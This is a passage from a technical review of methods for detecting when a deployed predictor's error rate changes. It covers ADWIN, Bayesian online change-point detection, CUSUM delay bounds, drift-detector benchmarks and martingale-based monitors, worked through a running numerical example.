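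A variant called EDDM monitors the number of events between successive errors. According to Khan and Sadaoui, it raises an alarm when the average distance plus two standard deviations falls below 90% of its highest value. They recommend it for gradual changes but warn that noise can easily trigger it. EDDM also averages over the whole history, and because the 90% is fixed, more history doesn't tighten the threshold. In the running example, if errors occur at random at the stated rates, the average distance falls from 5.6 events to 3.3, but EDDM takes about 2,600 events after the change to raise an alarm.

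### ADWIN

Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà designed ADWIN (adaptive windowing) in 2007 to choose the length of the history automatically. It keeps a window of recent errors, which grows as long as nothing seems to change. After each event it considers the ways of splitting the window into an older part with $n_0$ events and a newer part with $n_1$, and compares their error rates. If the rates differ by at least $\varepsilon_{\text{cut}}$ at any split, the method raises an alarm and drops the oldest events:

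$$\varepsilon_{\text{cut}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}, \qquad n = n_0 + n_1$$

The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent bounded values can differ from its expected value. The bound holds for any error rate, so the owner supplies only $\delta$, the maximum probability of a false cut at each step. $\delta$ is divided by $n$ inside the logarithm because the method tests many splits.

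Take $\delta = 0.002$, a common software default, and the split exactly at the change. After 500 new events the bound is 0.133. The difference in error rates is 0.12, so there is no cut. After 623 new events $m$ is 586 and the logarithm is 16.87:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{cut}} = \sqrt{\frac{16.87}{2 \times 586}} = 0.1199$$

The difference is now large enough, so the detector cuts the window. Bifet and Gavaldà also give a formula that uses the variance of the errors and is usually tighter when errors are rare. With that formula, the detector would cut the window after 531 events.

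A long stable history is less of a problem here than for DDM, because the method compares new events directly with old ones and doesn't have to wait for the new events to shift an overall average. Storing every error in a long window would take a lot of memory, so the practical version keeps totals for blocks of events, with larger blocks for older events. The number of blocks grows only with the logarithm of the window's length.

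ADWIN typically fails by missing small changes. With 10,000 old events, $m$ stays below 10,000 however many new events arrive, so the bound stays above 0.029. If the error rate rose from 0.18 to 0.20, the basic version would therefore never cut at the point of the change. A rise to 0.23 would take more than 5,000 new events to detect. An owner with a tolerance of 0.05 may welcome this insensitivity, but it depends on the amount of history and on $\delta$, not on the owner's tolerance.

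### Bayesian online change-point detection

CUSUM bases its decision on the single most likely change point. The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, described by Xie and colleagues, adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change points. The method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives each possible change point a probability and doesn't require knowing the new error rate in advance.

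Their method tracks the run length $r_t$, the number of events since the last change. After each event there are two possibilities for every run length: the run continues and grows by one, or it ends and the run length returns to zero. The probability that a run ends is the hazard rate $H$. If changes are equally likely at any time and occur once every $\lambda$ events on average, $H = 1/\lambda$. The method then updates the joint probability of each run length and the data:

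$$P(r_t = r+1,\, e_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1} = r,\, e_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t^{(r)}\,(1-H)$$

$$P(r_t = 0,\, e_{1:t}) = \sum_{r} P(r_{t-1} = r,\, e_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t^{(r)}\,H$$

Here $\pi_t^{(r)}$ is the probability of the latest event given the events in that run. Dividing each result by the sum over all run lengths gives probabilities that sum to 1. If the stream consists of zeros and ones and every error rate is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next event is an error, after a run of $r$ events with $k$ errors, is $(k+1)/(r+2)$.

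As a simplified example, suppose a run of 10,000 events with 1,800 errors has probability 0.99, and a run of 20 events with 7 errors has probability 0.01. The chance that the next prediction is wrong is 0.18 under the long run and 0.36 under the short one. If it is wrong, the short run's probability doubles to about 0.02. The short run becomes the more likely explanation only after many such steps.

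With a constant hazard rate, the probability of $r_t = 0$ is exactly $1/\lambda$ after every event, whatever the data, because the two formulas differ only in the factors $H$ and $1-H$. That probability therefore can't be used to trigger an alarm. Evidence for a change appears only later, as a growing probability of short runs, so a workable rule is to raise an alarm when the probability that the current run is shorter than 1,000 events exceeds one half. In the running example with $\lambda = 10{,}000$, this happens about 180 events after the change, and the probability reaches 0.9 after about 240.

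The assumed change rate works much like a threshold. With $\lambda$ at one million, the same alarm takes about 300 events instead of 180. A small $\lambda$ gives quick alarms, but also false alarms when errors cluster by chance. Adams and MacKay set $\lambda$ to 250 for daily returns of the Dow Jones index, or one expected change per trading year, and to 1,000 for weekly counts of coal-mining disasters. *BLAST* (2025), which extends their method to streams of images, recommends a constant rate when nothing is known about how changes arise, and otherwise a hazard function based on what is known.

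The exact method needs the most memory of the five, because the list of possible run lengths grows with every event. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least probable run lengths when their total probability is below a level such as 0.0001, which keeps the average memory and computation per event roughly proportional to the expected run length. The method also assumes that the error rate is constant within each run and that the rate after a change is independent of the rate before it. A daily cycle in the errors violates the first assumption and can cause the method to report changes every morning and evening.

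### Reacting only when the predictor gets worse

CUSUM, Page–Hinkley and DDM in the forms above are one-sided, since only a rise in errors can trigger them. Two-sided detectors, such as ADWIN and the Bayesian method, also respond to improvements. If alarms triggered retraining automatically, a two-sided detector could have caused the security model Tiresias to be replaced while it was performing better than ever, after its precision rose in December.

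Both methods are easy to make one-sided. With ADWIN, the owner can let the window shrink after an improvement but suppress the alarm if the newer part has the lower error rate. The Bayesian method also provides a probability distribution over the current error rate, so the owner can calculate the probability that the rate exceeds 0.23, which is closer to what the owner wants to know than the probability of a change. In the example, after 240 events at the new rate, that probability is above 0.99 for a run that began at the change.

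A one-sided rule can still mislead if its baseline moves. Suppose the error rate is 0.18 for 10,000 events, falls to 0.10 for the next 10,000 because the stream has become easier to predict, and then returns to 0.18. The predictor is now as accurate as it was at release, but DDM compares the present with the best period in its history, so it would raise an alarm about 2,900 events after the return. A CUSUM with its baseline fixed at the release error rate would treat the return as no change.

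### Finding where the change began

An alarm comes after the change that caused it, so it has two dates, the time of the alarm and the estimated change point. The later the alarm, the longer the owner keeps using a bad predictor. The owner can use the estimated change point to choose events for retraining, since the events after it should reflect the new behaviour.

CUSUM can estimate when the change happened without extra computation. Xie and colleagues explain that the sum of scores without resets is lowest near the change point, and that this minimum occurs the last time the CUSUM statistic was at zero. That time is the maximum likelihood estimate, the change point that makes the observed errors most probable. Hinkley (1970), in *Inference about the change-point in a sequence of random variables*, derived the large-sample distribution of this estimate when the mean of normally distributed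 data changes.

These are the results for the running example:

| Detector | Alarm at event | Estimated start of the change | Events since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, threshold 9.21 | 10,217 | last zero, about 10,000 | 217 |
| Page–Hinkley, margin 0.05 | 10,201 | last minimum, about 10,000 | 201 |
| DDM | 10,691 | warning, 10,334 | 357 |
| ADWIN, basic bound | 10,623 | strongest split, about 10,000 | 623 |
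| Bayesian, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | about 10,180 | start of the likeliest run, about 10,000 | about 180 |

The alarm times cannot be used as a ranking, because the settings allow different numbers of false alarms. The change-point estimates are also less exact in practice than in the table. Moving the assumed change point by 25 events in either direction changes the log-likelihood by only about one unit, so an error of a few dozen events would not be unusual. Waiting for more data hardly helps, because events far from the change contain almost no information about its exact position. The estimates are also biased, because the detector stops when the errors look unusually bad.

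Misestimating the change point by a few dozen events matters much less than ignoring it. The general scheme in Khan and Sadaoui's survey retrains on a fixed number of recent events. If that number is 1,000 and the CUSUM alarm comes at event 10,217, then 783 of the training events come from before the change. A model trained on those 1,000 events would mostly relearn the old behaviour. DDM's stored examples all come from after the change, but it discards the first 333 usable ones.

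Just after an alarm, ADWIN's remaining window is a poor training set, although the method is often described as keeping only current data. ADWIN drops the oldest events only until no split of the window shows a significant difference. At the first cut the difference is barely significant, so ADWIN can stop after dropping a small part of the old data. In the running example, the window still holds about 1,100 events from before the change when 1,000 have arrived since. An owner who wants clean data can record the split with the strongest evidence and keep only the events after it.

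Gama, Medas and colleagues tested whether DDM picks useful training data on the Electricity stream of Australian prices. To predict the final day, DDM kept only the latest 3,836 records. A decision tree trained on those had an error rate of 0.104, compared with 0.187 for a tree trained on all earlier data and 0.125 for one trained on the last year. The best training period they could find by searching with the test labels also gave 0.104. A day has only 48 records, so the first three error rates correspond to five, nine and six errors. The final week has 336 records and gives better evidence that discarding old data helped. DDM's error rate for that week was 0.199, compared with 0.235 for all earlier data and 0.190 for the best period. Nobody knows, however, whether the stream changed at the point where DDM cut it.

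Gradual drift has no single right place to cut, and the estimated change point usually falls somewhere within the transition. A later cut gives cleaner data but less of it. A change point estimated from the error stream can also be too late. In the earlier example of expense claims, the 0-1 loss stays the same when the company starts to return claims instead of rejecting them. If approvals later also become rarer, a detector that uses 0-1 loss will place the change point at the fall in approvals, and the owner will discard earlier events that already follow the new rule for returned claims.

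## How quickly and reliably can a change be detected?

Any detector can be made faster by accepting more false alarms. A fair comparison therefore sets the same false alarm rate for every detector and measures how long each takes to detect a real change.

### Measuring false alarms and delay

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the expected time until the first false alarm. For a predictor that makes 1,000 predictions a day, an average run length of 10,000 predictions is about ten days.

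A stricter criterion is the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, explain that a detector with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, so one with a 95% chance of never doing so must have an infinite average run length. They recommend the stricter criterion where false alarms have unacceptable consequences, and the average run length where an occasional false alarm is tolerable.

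A detector can have a long average run length, the average time until a false alarm, and still often raise false alarms early. For example, a detector that raises a false alarm at the first event half the time, and otherwise after 20,000 events, has an average run length of about 10,000. CUSUM is less prone to early false alarms than this detector because its waiting time for one is roughly exponential. With the same average run length, it has about a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 events.

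The detection delay is the number of events between the change point and the alarm. It depends on what happened just before the change, because a few unlucky errors may already have pushed the sum halfway to the threshold. Gary Lorden therefore judged detectors by their worst-case delay over all change points and all earlier data. For CUSUM, this worst case occurs when the sum is zero at the change point. Moshe Pollak later proposed a milder measure, described in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), which averages the delay over the earlier data and takes the worst case only over change points.

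### The fastest possible detection

In 1971 Lorden proved that CUSUM's worst-case delay is the best possible to a first approximation, as the required average run length $\gamma$ grows. George Moustakides improved on this in 1986. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), he showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) adds that this holds for every value of $\gamma$ and gives the approximate delay:

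$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{after} \,\|\, \text{before})}$$

The KL divergence here compares the distribution of errors after the change with the one before it. It equals the average score that CUSUM adds per event once the change has happened. If the error rate goes from $p_0$ to $p_1$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

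For a rise from 0.18 to 0.30 this is 0.0425. With $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the logarithm is 9.21 and the formula gives the same 217 events as the earlier CUSUM example. A rise from 0.18 to 0.20 has a divergence of only 0.0013, and the delay is about 7,000 events:

| Error rate after the change | KL divergence | Delay by the formula | Extra errors before the alarm | Delay with the threshold tuned to $\gamma = 10{,}000$ |
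|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.0425 | 217 | 26 | about 120 |
| 0.23 | 0.0079 | 1,160 | 58 | about 430 |
| 0.20 | 0.0013 | 7,000 | 140 | about 1,400 |

The table includes the last column because the formula is accurate only for very large $\gamma$. The formula corresponds to a CUSUM with threshold $\ln\gamma$, whose average run length is much longer than $\gamma$: about 350,000 events in the first row and about 8 million in the last. An owner who accepts a false alarm every 10,000 events can use a lower threshold and get the shorter delays in the last column. Since CUSUM is exactly optimal, those delays are close to the minimum for the worst case. All the delays are averages, and a single delay in the first row could easily be 100 events longer or shorter.

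Raising $\gamma$ from ten thousand to a million makes false alarms much rarer but lengthens the formula's delay by only half, from 217 to 325 events. The delay depends much more on the size of the change. For a small rise $\Delta$ in the error rate, the divergence is roughly $\Delta^2 / 2p_0(1-p_0)$, so a rise half as large takes four times as long to detect. The predictor also makes more extra errors in total before the alarm when the change is small. No detector can remove this limit, but an owner with a tolerance of 0.05 doesn't need to detect a rise to 0.20.

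Slow drift is harder to detect than a sudden change of the same final size, because its early stages produce almost no evidence. Suppose the error rate climbs evenly from 0.18 to 0.30 over 10,000 events. Even a CUSUM designed for that exact slope would take about 3,900 events to accumulate 9.21 units of evidence. By then the error rate would be 0.227 and the predictor would have made about 90 extra errors, compared with 26 for the sudden change. In practice the slope is unknown, so detection will usually take longer.

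### Errors that come in runs

These calculations assume independent errors, but a sequence predictor's errors tend to come in runs. Successive predictions use mostly the same history, so an unfamiliar event that causes one error stays in the input and may cause more. For example, a heat wave can make a whole day of demand forecasts inaccurate.

Suppose the overall error rate is still 0.18, but errors cluster, so the chance of an error is 0.50 right after an error and 0.11 right after a correct prediction. A CUSUM with the earlier scores and a threshold of 9.21 would then raise a false alarm about every 4,000 events instead of every 350,000.

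One fix is to group events into blocks, such as days or whole cases, and treat each block's error rate as a single observation. These error rates are nearly independent if the blocks are much longer than a typical run of errors. The owner has to measure their variance from past blocks, because the usual formula for independent errors underestimates it. In the example, the true variance is about 2.3 times the formula's value. Blocking also delays any alarm until the end of a block.

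Modelling the errors avoids that wait. If the error rate rises to 0.30 and errors cluster as strongly as before, the chance of an error becomes 0.57 after an error and 0.18 after a correct prediction. When CUSUM uses these conditional probabilities in its scores, the first error in a run still adds 0.511, but each further error adds only 0.137. The evidence per event falls from 0.0425 to 0.0196, so the delay given by the formula rises from 217 events to about 470. Some extra delay is unavoidable because clustered errors contain less information. The error model should stay fixed during monitoring, since one that keeps learning may treat the new errors as normal.

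An owner who doesn't trust any such model can run the detector on old error streams and raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. In the example, a threshold of about 20 restores the average run length of 350,000, and the delay is again about 470 events. The old streams must stay in their original order, because shuffling breaks up the runs. They must also be long, because with an average run length of 10,000, a record of 100,000 events contains only about ten false alarms, and the estimated run length could easily be off by a third. Unnoticed real changes in the record will push the threshold too high.

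### Benchmarks with known change points

Testing a detector requires knowing when the changes happened, which is unknown for most real streams. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore inserted changes into seven real streams of 8,563 to 100,000 records. They first shuffled each stream to remove any drift already in it, then altered all records after a random point. In one version they swapped the label of one class for another, which changes the rule the model has to learn. They repeated each test 50 times and counted an alarm as correct if it came within 500 to 2,500 records of the change, depending on the stream. They chose a detector's settings for each stream using only the other six.

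Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that were correct) with recall (roughly the share of changes that the detector found). The model was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that learns from each record as it arrives. These are the scores for sudden label swaps, with two of the best detectors, SEED and STEPD, added to the more familiar ones. Both compare recent errors with older ones. The last two columns are for the Electricity stream of Australian prices, with the Hoeffding tree and with OzaBoost, which combines several models:

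| Detector | F1, seven streams | Recall, seven streams | F1, Electricity, Hoeffding tree | F1, Electricity, OzaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| STEPD | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| CUSUM | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| DDM | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

These scores are low even after tuning. When the labels changed gradually, only 23% of SEED's alarms were correct. The GMA detector found every label swap, sudden or gradual, but at least 90% of its alarms were false. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that detectors rank largely the same across different learners. That is true of SEED and STEPD, but Page–Hinkley is nearly useless with one learner and ties for second place with another.

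The low scores are consistent with CUSUM's optimality theorem, which assumes that the error rate moves once between two known values and stays there. In this benchmark the new error rate was unknown, and the model kept learning after the change, so its error rate could fall again before the detector had enough evidence. Changes should be easier to detect in a frozen predictor, which doesn't recover in this way. Shuffling made the test easier in one respect, because it removed the runs of errors that cause false alarms in real sequences.

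In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) tested ten detectors at their default settings on 16 streams. Some streams were synthetic, and the others came from INSECTS, a set of sensor recordings of insects with documented change points. To reduce the influence of the learner, they took errors from a simple model that predicts the most common class among similar recent records. Their overall score is the product of the share of changes detected, the share of alarms that were not false, and a factor for speed. ADWIN detected the most changes. Page–Hinkley and DDM were slow but raised few false alarms, and their overall scores were competitive.

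The two benchmarks therefore disagree about Page–Hinkley. Cerqueira and colleagues found it ineffective with both default and tuned settings and suspect a fundamental limitation. They also rank SEED first, whereas Iovine and colleagues list it among the detectors more prone to false alarms. The studies differ in streams, learners, settings and scores, so it is impossible to tell which difference is responsible. The learner alone could explain the disagreement. On one gradual stream, Iovine and colleagues ran DDM on the errors of two classifiers. With naive Bayes, DDM averaged 238,456 records between false alarms and had the best score of the three detectors compared. With a Hoeffding tree, it averaged 1,408 records and had the worst score.

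Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, ran a smaller test with an online logistic model on ten streams of each kind, each 20,000 records long. At default settings, DDM raised an alarm on 80% of the streams without any change. Oda then looked for settings that gave no false alarms on separate unchanged streams. No DDM setting in the range tried achieved this. One Page–Hinkley setting did, but with it the detector missed every change in SEA, a popular synthetic stream whose changes are fairly small. ADWIN missed 60% of them. Oda's own detector made no mistakes, but it needed 500 to 1,650 records to react. Its 40 runs without a false alarm are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 9%.

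Researchers disagree about which alarms are false. Cerqueira and colleagues made one class rarer and counted an alarm after that change as correct. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, regard such an alarm as false if the model still recognises each class as well as before. For an owner, the alarm is correct if the new mix of classes raises the expected loss beyond the tolerance.

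### Monitoring a model that keeps learning

In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) studied how well detectors work on a model that adapts by itself. They simulated 1,080 financial series, each with one change. Page–Hinkley detected 932 of the changes from the errors of a Hoeffding tree, but none from the errors of an adaptive random forest, a group of such trees that replaces outdated members. Page–Hinkley adds up evidence of a change until the sum reaches a threshold, and the forest recovered so quickly that the errors stopped before then. ADWIN, which compares averages instead, detected 1,063 of the changes from the same forest's errors.

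Larger changes were sometimes harder to detect, because the forest adapted to them faster. In another simulation, a CUSUM with a threshold of 25 detected 92% of changes that raised the error rate by about 0.33, but only 4% of those that raised it by 0.50. Changes that raised it by less than 0.12 were undetectable at any threshold that kept false alarms within the chosen limit.

A missed alarm may do little harm to predictions if the forest has already recovered, but it matters when people need to know that behaviour has changed, for example because attackers are using a new method. Stopping the forest from replacing trees did not make changes reliably detectable, because the remaining trees kept learning. In one test, it raised the number of detected changes from 0 to 49 out of 100. When Minato and colleagues used a separate, non-adaptive random forest instead, the detector missed none of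 the large changes, but accuracy after the largest was about 0.75, compared with 0.99 for the adaptive forest. An owner could avoid choosing between accuracy and detection by using the adaptive model for predictions and monitoring a frozen copy on the same events.

### Do better alarms lead to better predictions?

Many studies judge a detector by the accuracy of the model it helps to update. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, tested whether detectors that perform well also lead to accurate models. They generated 500 streams from each of four synthetic sources, with 1,000 records per stream and one sudden change near the middle. Three kinds of model learned continuously and restarted from scratch after each alarm. For comparison, they included a perfect detector and models that never restarted.

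Whether detection reduced errors depended on how severe the change was. It clearly did on the Sine streams, where the labels flip. On the milder SEA streams, models with a correct alarm made more errors than models without one, and even resetting at exactly the right moment gave almost no improvement. More false alarms were associated with more errors in 26 of the 36 combinations of stream, model and detector, as was a first alarm further from the change in 23. Several correct alarms for the same change could also increase errors, because each one discarded what the model had just learned.

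Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, found nearly the opposite for false alarms, with accuracy tending to be higher when there were more of them. Accuracy was also higher when fewer changes went undetected. The difference in false-alarm results is probably due to the type of model. Komorniczak's models were frozen between alarms and had learned from a single batch of 200 records, so rebuilding one after a false alarm discarded very little learning and might adapt it to a change that the detector had missed. Vaquet and Hinder's models were still improving, and a reset discarded that progress. Komorniczak also cites an experiment by Albert Bifet, one of ADWIN's designers, in which rebuilding the model at fixed intervals gave better accuracy than any of the detectors tested.

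The choice of model can matter more than the choice of detector. Khan and Sadaoui retrained models after each alarm and compared their AUC scores. On synthetic streams with sudden changes, a Hoeffding tree averaged 0.60 or 0.61 with each of six window-based detectors, while an adaptive random forest averaged 0.94. Their results for real streams are less reliable, because two detectors have identical scores in every case.

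Of these accuracy tests, only *AdaptLSTM* (2026) uses a neural sequence predictor, which forecasts the workload of cloud computers. When ADWIN, DDM or Page–Hinkley triggered the updates, the average error was about 0.177, the same as with no updates. Updating every five or eight steps without a detector gave a lower error. The test had only 301 steps, so the detectors may have had too little data to raise a useful alarm.

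## How can one watch continuously without false alarms piling up?

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the owner fixes the sample size in advance and tests only once. An owner who tests each day's errors separately at that level has a better than even chance of a false alarm within 14 days. If each test instead covers all errors since release, the chance grows more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data. A false alarm is still certain eventually, because the average of an unchanged stream sooner or later strays from its true value by more than any fixed number of standard errors (the law of the iterated logarithm). Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, adds that ADWIN has the same problem, because its guarantee covers a single window and the number of implicit tests keeps growing with the stream.

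Podkopaev and Ramdas used simulated zeros and ones with a mean of 0.6 to show the effect of repeated checking. They chose a textbook lower bound for the mean that should be wrong 10% of the time. When they calculated it once, it was wrong that often. When they recalculated it as data arrived, up to 1,000 events, the chance that it had been wrong at some point soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the checks restores the guarantee, but it ignores the overlap between checks and makes the bounds much looser than necessary.

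### Fair bets

A better solution comes from gambling. Suppose a gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the predictor in the running example has become unacceptably bad. The owner's limit is an error rate of 0.23, and the gambler suspects 0.30. Each wrong prediction multiplies the stake by 0.30/0.23 = 1.304, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.70/0.77 = 0.909. If the error rate is exactly 0.23, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 1:

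$$0.23 \times 1.304 + 0.77 \times 0.909 = 1$$

If the error rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average. The logarithms of these multipliers are the CUSUM scores for a limit of 0.23, but the gambler's stake never resets.

Statisticians call the stake in a fair game a martingale. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, limits the chance that it ever becomes large:

$$P(\text{the stake ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

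A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 and plans to stop on reaching 20 will end up with at most 1 on average. If more than 5% of such gamblers reached 20, their average would be above 1. An owner who sets the alarm at a stake of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm, however long or often they check.

The same idea gives a lower bound on an unknown error rate. Each possible rate is assigned a gambler who bets that the true rate is higher. The lower bound is the smallest rate whose gambler's wealth has not yet reached $1/\delta$. It can exceed the true rate only if the gambler assigned to the true rate has reached $1/\delta$, and the chance that this ever happens is at most $\delta$. Such a bound is time-uniform, meaning that it holds at all times at once, but it is somewhat looser than a bound for a single test.

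### Testing whether a change is harmful

Podkopaev and Ramdas used these bounds to build a monitor for harmful change. The monitor tests for evidence against the null hypothesis that the deployed model's risk is at most the tolerance $\varepsilon$ above its risk at release.

Neither risk is known. For the risk at release, they calculate an upper bound $U$ from $n$ labelled cases held back from training. The simplest version, which Zhang and colleagues write out, uses Hoeffding's inequality:

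$$U = \hat R_{\text{release}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_S)}{2n}}$$

This bound is too low with probability at most $\delta_S$. For the deployed risk, they update a time-uniform lower bound $L_t$ after each event or batch, and the chance that it is ever too high is at most $\delta_T$. The monitor raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

A false alarm can happen only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, so the chance of ever raising one is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$. An owner who prefers an absolute floor can put it on the right-hand side instead, and then needs no held-out data.

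The loss must be bounded, which rules out logarithmic loss. For predicted probabilities, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest the Brier score, the squared difference between the probabilities and the outcome, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Squared error on electricity demand can be used only if demand has a known maximum.

A small held-out sample can keep the monitor from detecting a harmful change. Suppose the running example's owner has 1,000 held-out events with an error rate of 0.18 and sets $\delta_S$ to 0.025. Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.043 to the alarm threshold, so the lower bound has to pass 0.273 instead of 0.23. If the error rate settled at 0.25, the monitor would probably never raise an alarm, even though the change would be harmful. With 10,000 held-out events, the addition falls to 0.014.

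In one of their experiments, a classifier separated two overlapping classes and was optimal when 25% of cases belonged to class 1. Their formula gives an error rate of 12.7% at that mix and 26.0% when class 1 makes up 75% of cases. The tolerance was five percentage points. With 1,000 held-out cases and bounds that account for the variance of the losses, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the observed error rate. They tried 20 class mixes, each with 2,000 new cases and 250 repetitions. The variance-based bounds detected harmful shifts more often than Hoeffding's, and after fewer cases.

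They also applied the monitor to a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten points. Of the three distortions they illustrate, only moving the digits around in the image was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest. The other two visibly changed the data but didn't push the error rate past the limit, so the monitor, which is meant to detect only harmful changes, correctly raised no alarm.

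### When errors depend on one another

The guarantee assumes that held-out cases are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that deployed cases are independent of one another, though their distribution may keep changing. A sequence predictor's errors tend to come in runs, so they violate the independence assumption.

Bets remain fair or losing even when errors are dependent, as long as the chance of an error, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds the limit. This condition is stricter than a low average error rate. In the earlier example of clustered errors, the average error rate was 0.18, but the chance of an error right after another error was 0.50. At that point the stake is multiplied by 1.11 on average, so the bet favours the gambler and Ville's inequality no longer applies.

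Grouping events into whole cases, as described for CUSUM, works here too, because the share of wrong predictions in a case is a bounded loss. If the cases are independent, the guarantee holds again, but for the average error per case, so a claim with three steps counts as much as one with thirty. If even whole cases or days affect one another, the owner has to test the monitor on old error streams instead.

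### A good history delays the alarm

When the risk varies over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the running risk. In the example, it passes 0.23 only about 7,143 events after the change. Even if every risk were known exactly, the monitor would have to wait that long, because the null hypothesis is true until then. With 10,000 held-out events, uncertainty about the risk at release extends the wait to about 11,300 events, and uncertainty in the lower bound extends it further.

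The same dilution occurs in their experiment with gradual drift, where the share of class 1 rose by ten percentage points every 200 cases. By their formula, the current error rate passed the limit after 400 cases, but the running risk passed it only after about 950.

A single bet that runs continuously can be slow to detect a rise in the current error rate, because it carries forward its earlier losses. The gambler who bets on 0.30 against 0.23 loses steadily while the error rate is 0.18, and after 10,000 events the stake is down to about $10^{-132}$. If the error rate then rises to 0.30, the stake takes about 23,600 more events to reach 20, whereas 231 would have been enough if the gambler had started at the change.

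An owner could start a new monitor every month, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm, and the data from before a mid-month change would still partly dilute the evidence of it.

### A new test at every event

In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed starting a new test at every event and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. If each test has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever raising a false alarm, the average run length is at least $1/\delta$. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) turned this idea into a general method for bets, including bets on data whose distribution is unknown.

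In their method, a new gambler with a stake of 1 arrives at every event, and the monitor adds up all the stakes. It doesn't have to store them separately, because all gamblers use the same multiplier $L_n$ for event $n$:

$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + 1), \qquad \text{alarm when } M_n \ge \gamma$$

If nothing harmful has happened, each gambler's expected wealth is at most the initial 1. The expected total at the time of the alarm is therefore at most the expected number of gamblers who have arrived, which is the expected time of the alarm. Since the total at the alarm is at least $\gamma$, the average run length is at least $\gamma$. This argument doesn't need independent events, only bets that are fair or losing given the past. Shin and colleagues prove upper limits on the detection delay under further assumptions, including that events after the change are independent of those before it.

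The monitor can use the largest stake instead of the sum. This method is CUSUM when the multiplier is a likelihood ratio. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum if the owner can't tune the threshold on past data, because at the same threshold the sum has the same guarantee and never raises an alarm later than the largest stake would.

An owner who wants a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm can give later gamblers smaller initial stakes, so that all initial stakes together add up to at most 1. The price is a delay that grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. These are the delays in the running example, with all gamblers betting on 0.30 against 0.23 and errors arriving at exactly the stated rates:

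| Monitor | Guarantee while the error rate is at most 0.23 | Events from change to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One gambler since release | at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | about 23,600 |
| New gambler at every event, largest stake | average run length of at least 10,000 | 709 |
| New gambler at every event, sum of stakes | average run length of at least 10,000 | about 350 |
| New gambler at every event, shrinking initial stakes | at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | about 920 |

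The first and last monitors have the same guarantee, so starting new bets makes detection about 25 times faster here. For the last row, the initial stake at event $k$ is $1/\ln(e+k-1) - 1/\ln(e+k)$, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend. The calculation assumes that the gamblers guessed the new error rate correctly. An owner who doesn't know the rate can run several monitors, each betting on a different one, and use their average. This keeps the guarantee, though taking the highest of them generally would not.

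Restarting also changes what counts as harm. A monitor that tracks running risk won't raise an alarm about one bad afternoon after a good year, but a restarted one can, because the error rate exceeded the limit for a while. Owners who don't want alarms about short episodes need a higher threshold.

Shin and colleagues tried their method on the point differences in games played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points, and looked for a rise in the average difference from −1 or less to more than 1. They set the detector to run for at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

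### Testing for any change

Other methods need neither a limit nor a baseline. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) bet against the hypothesis that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the observations is equally likely. A change point violates exchangeability because the new kind of observation appears only after the change.

The conformal test martingale of Vovk and colleagues first gives each observation a score, such as the true value minus the predicted one. It then ranks the latest score among all scores so far, breaking ties at random, and expresses the rank as a number between 0 and 1, called a conformal p-value. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed. Finally, it bets against uniformity. Vovk and colleagues split the stake into three parts: one gains from high ranks, one gains from low ranks,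 and one is not bet. After each observation, they redistribute 1% of the total equally among the parts. If the data stay exchangeable, the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so reaching it is a reason to retrain.

They tested the method on models that predict the quality of wine. After training on 1,000 white wines, each model received another 1,000 white wines and then 1,000 red ones. These are the median numbers of red wines before the alarm, over 1,000 repetitions:

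| Score | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value minus prediction | 55 | 70 | 156 |
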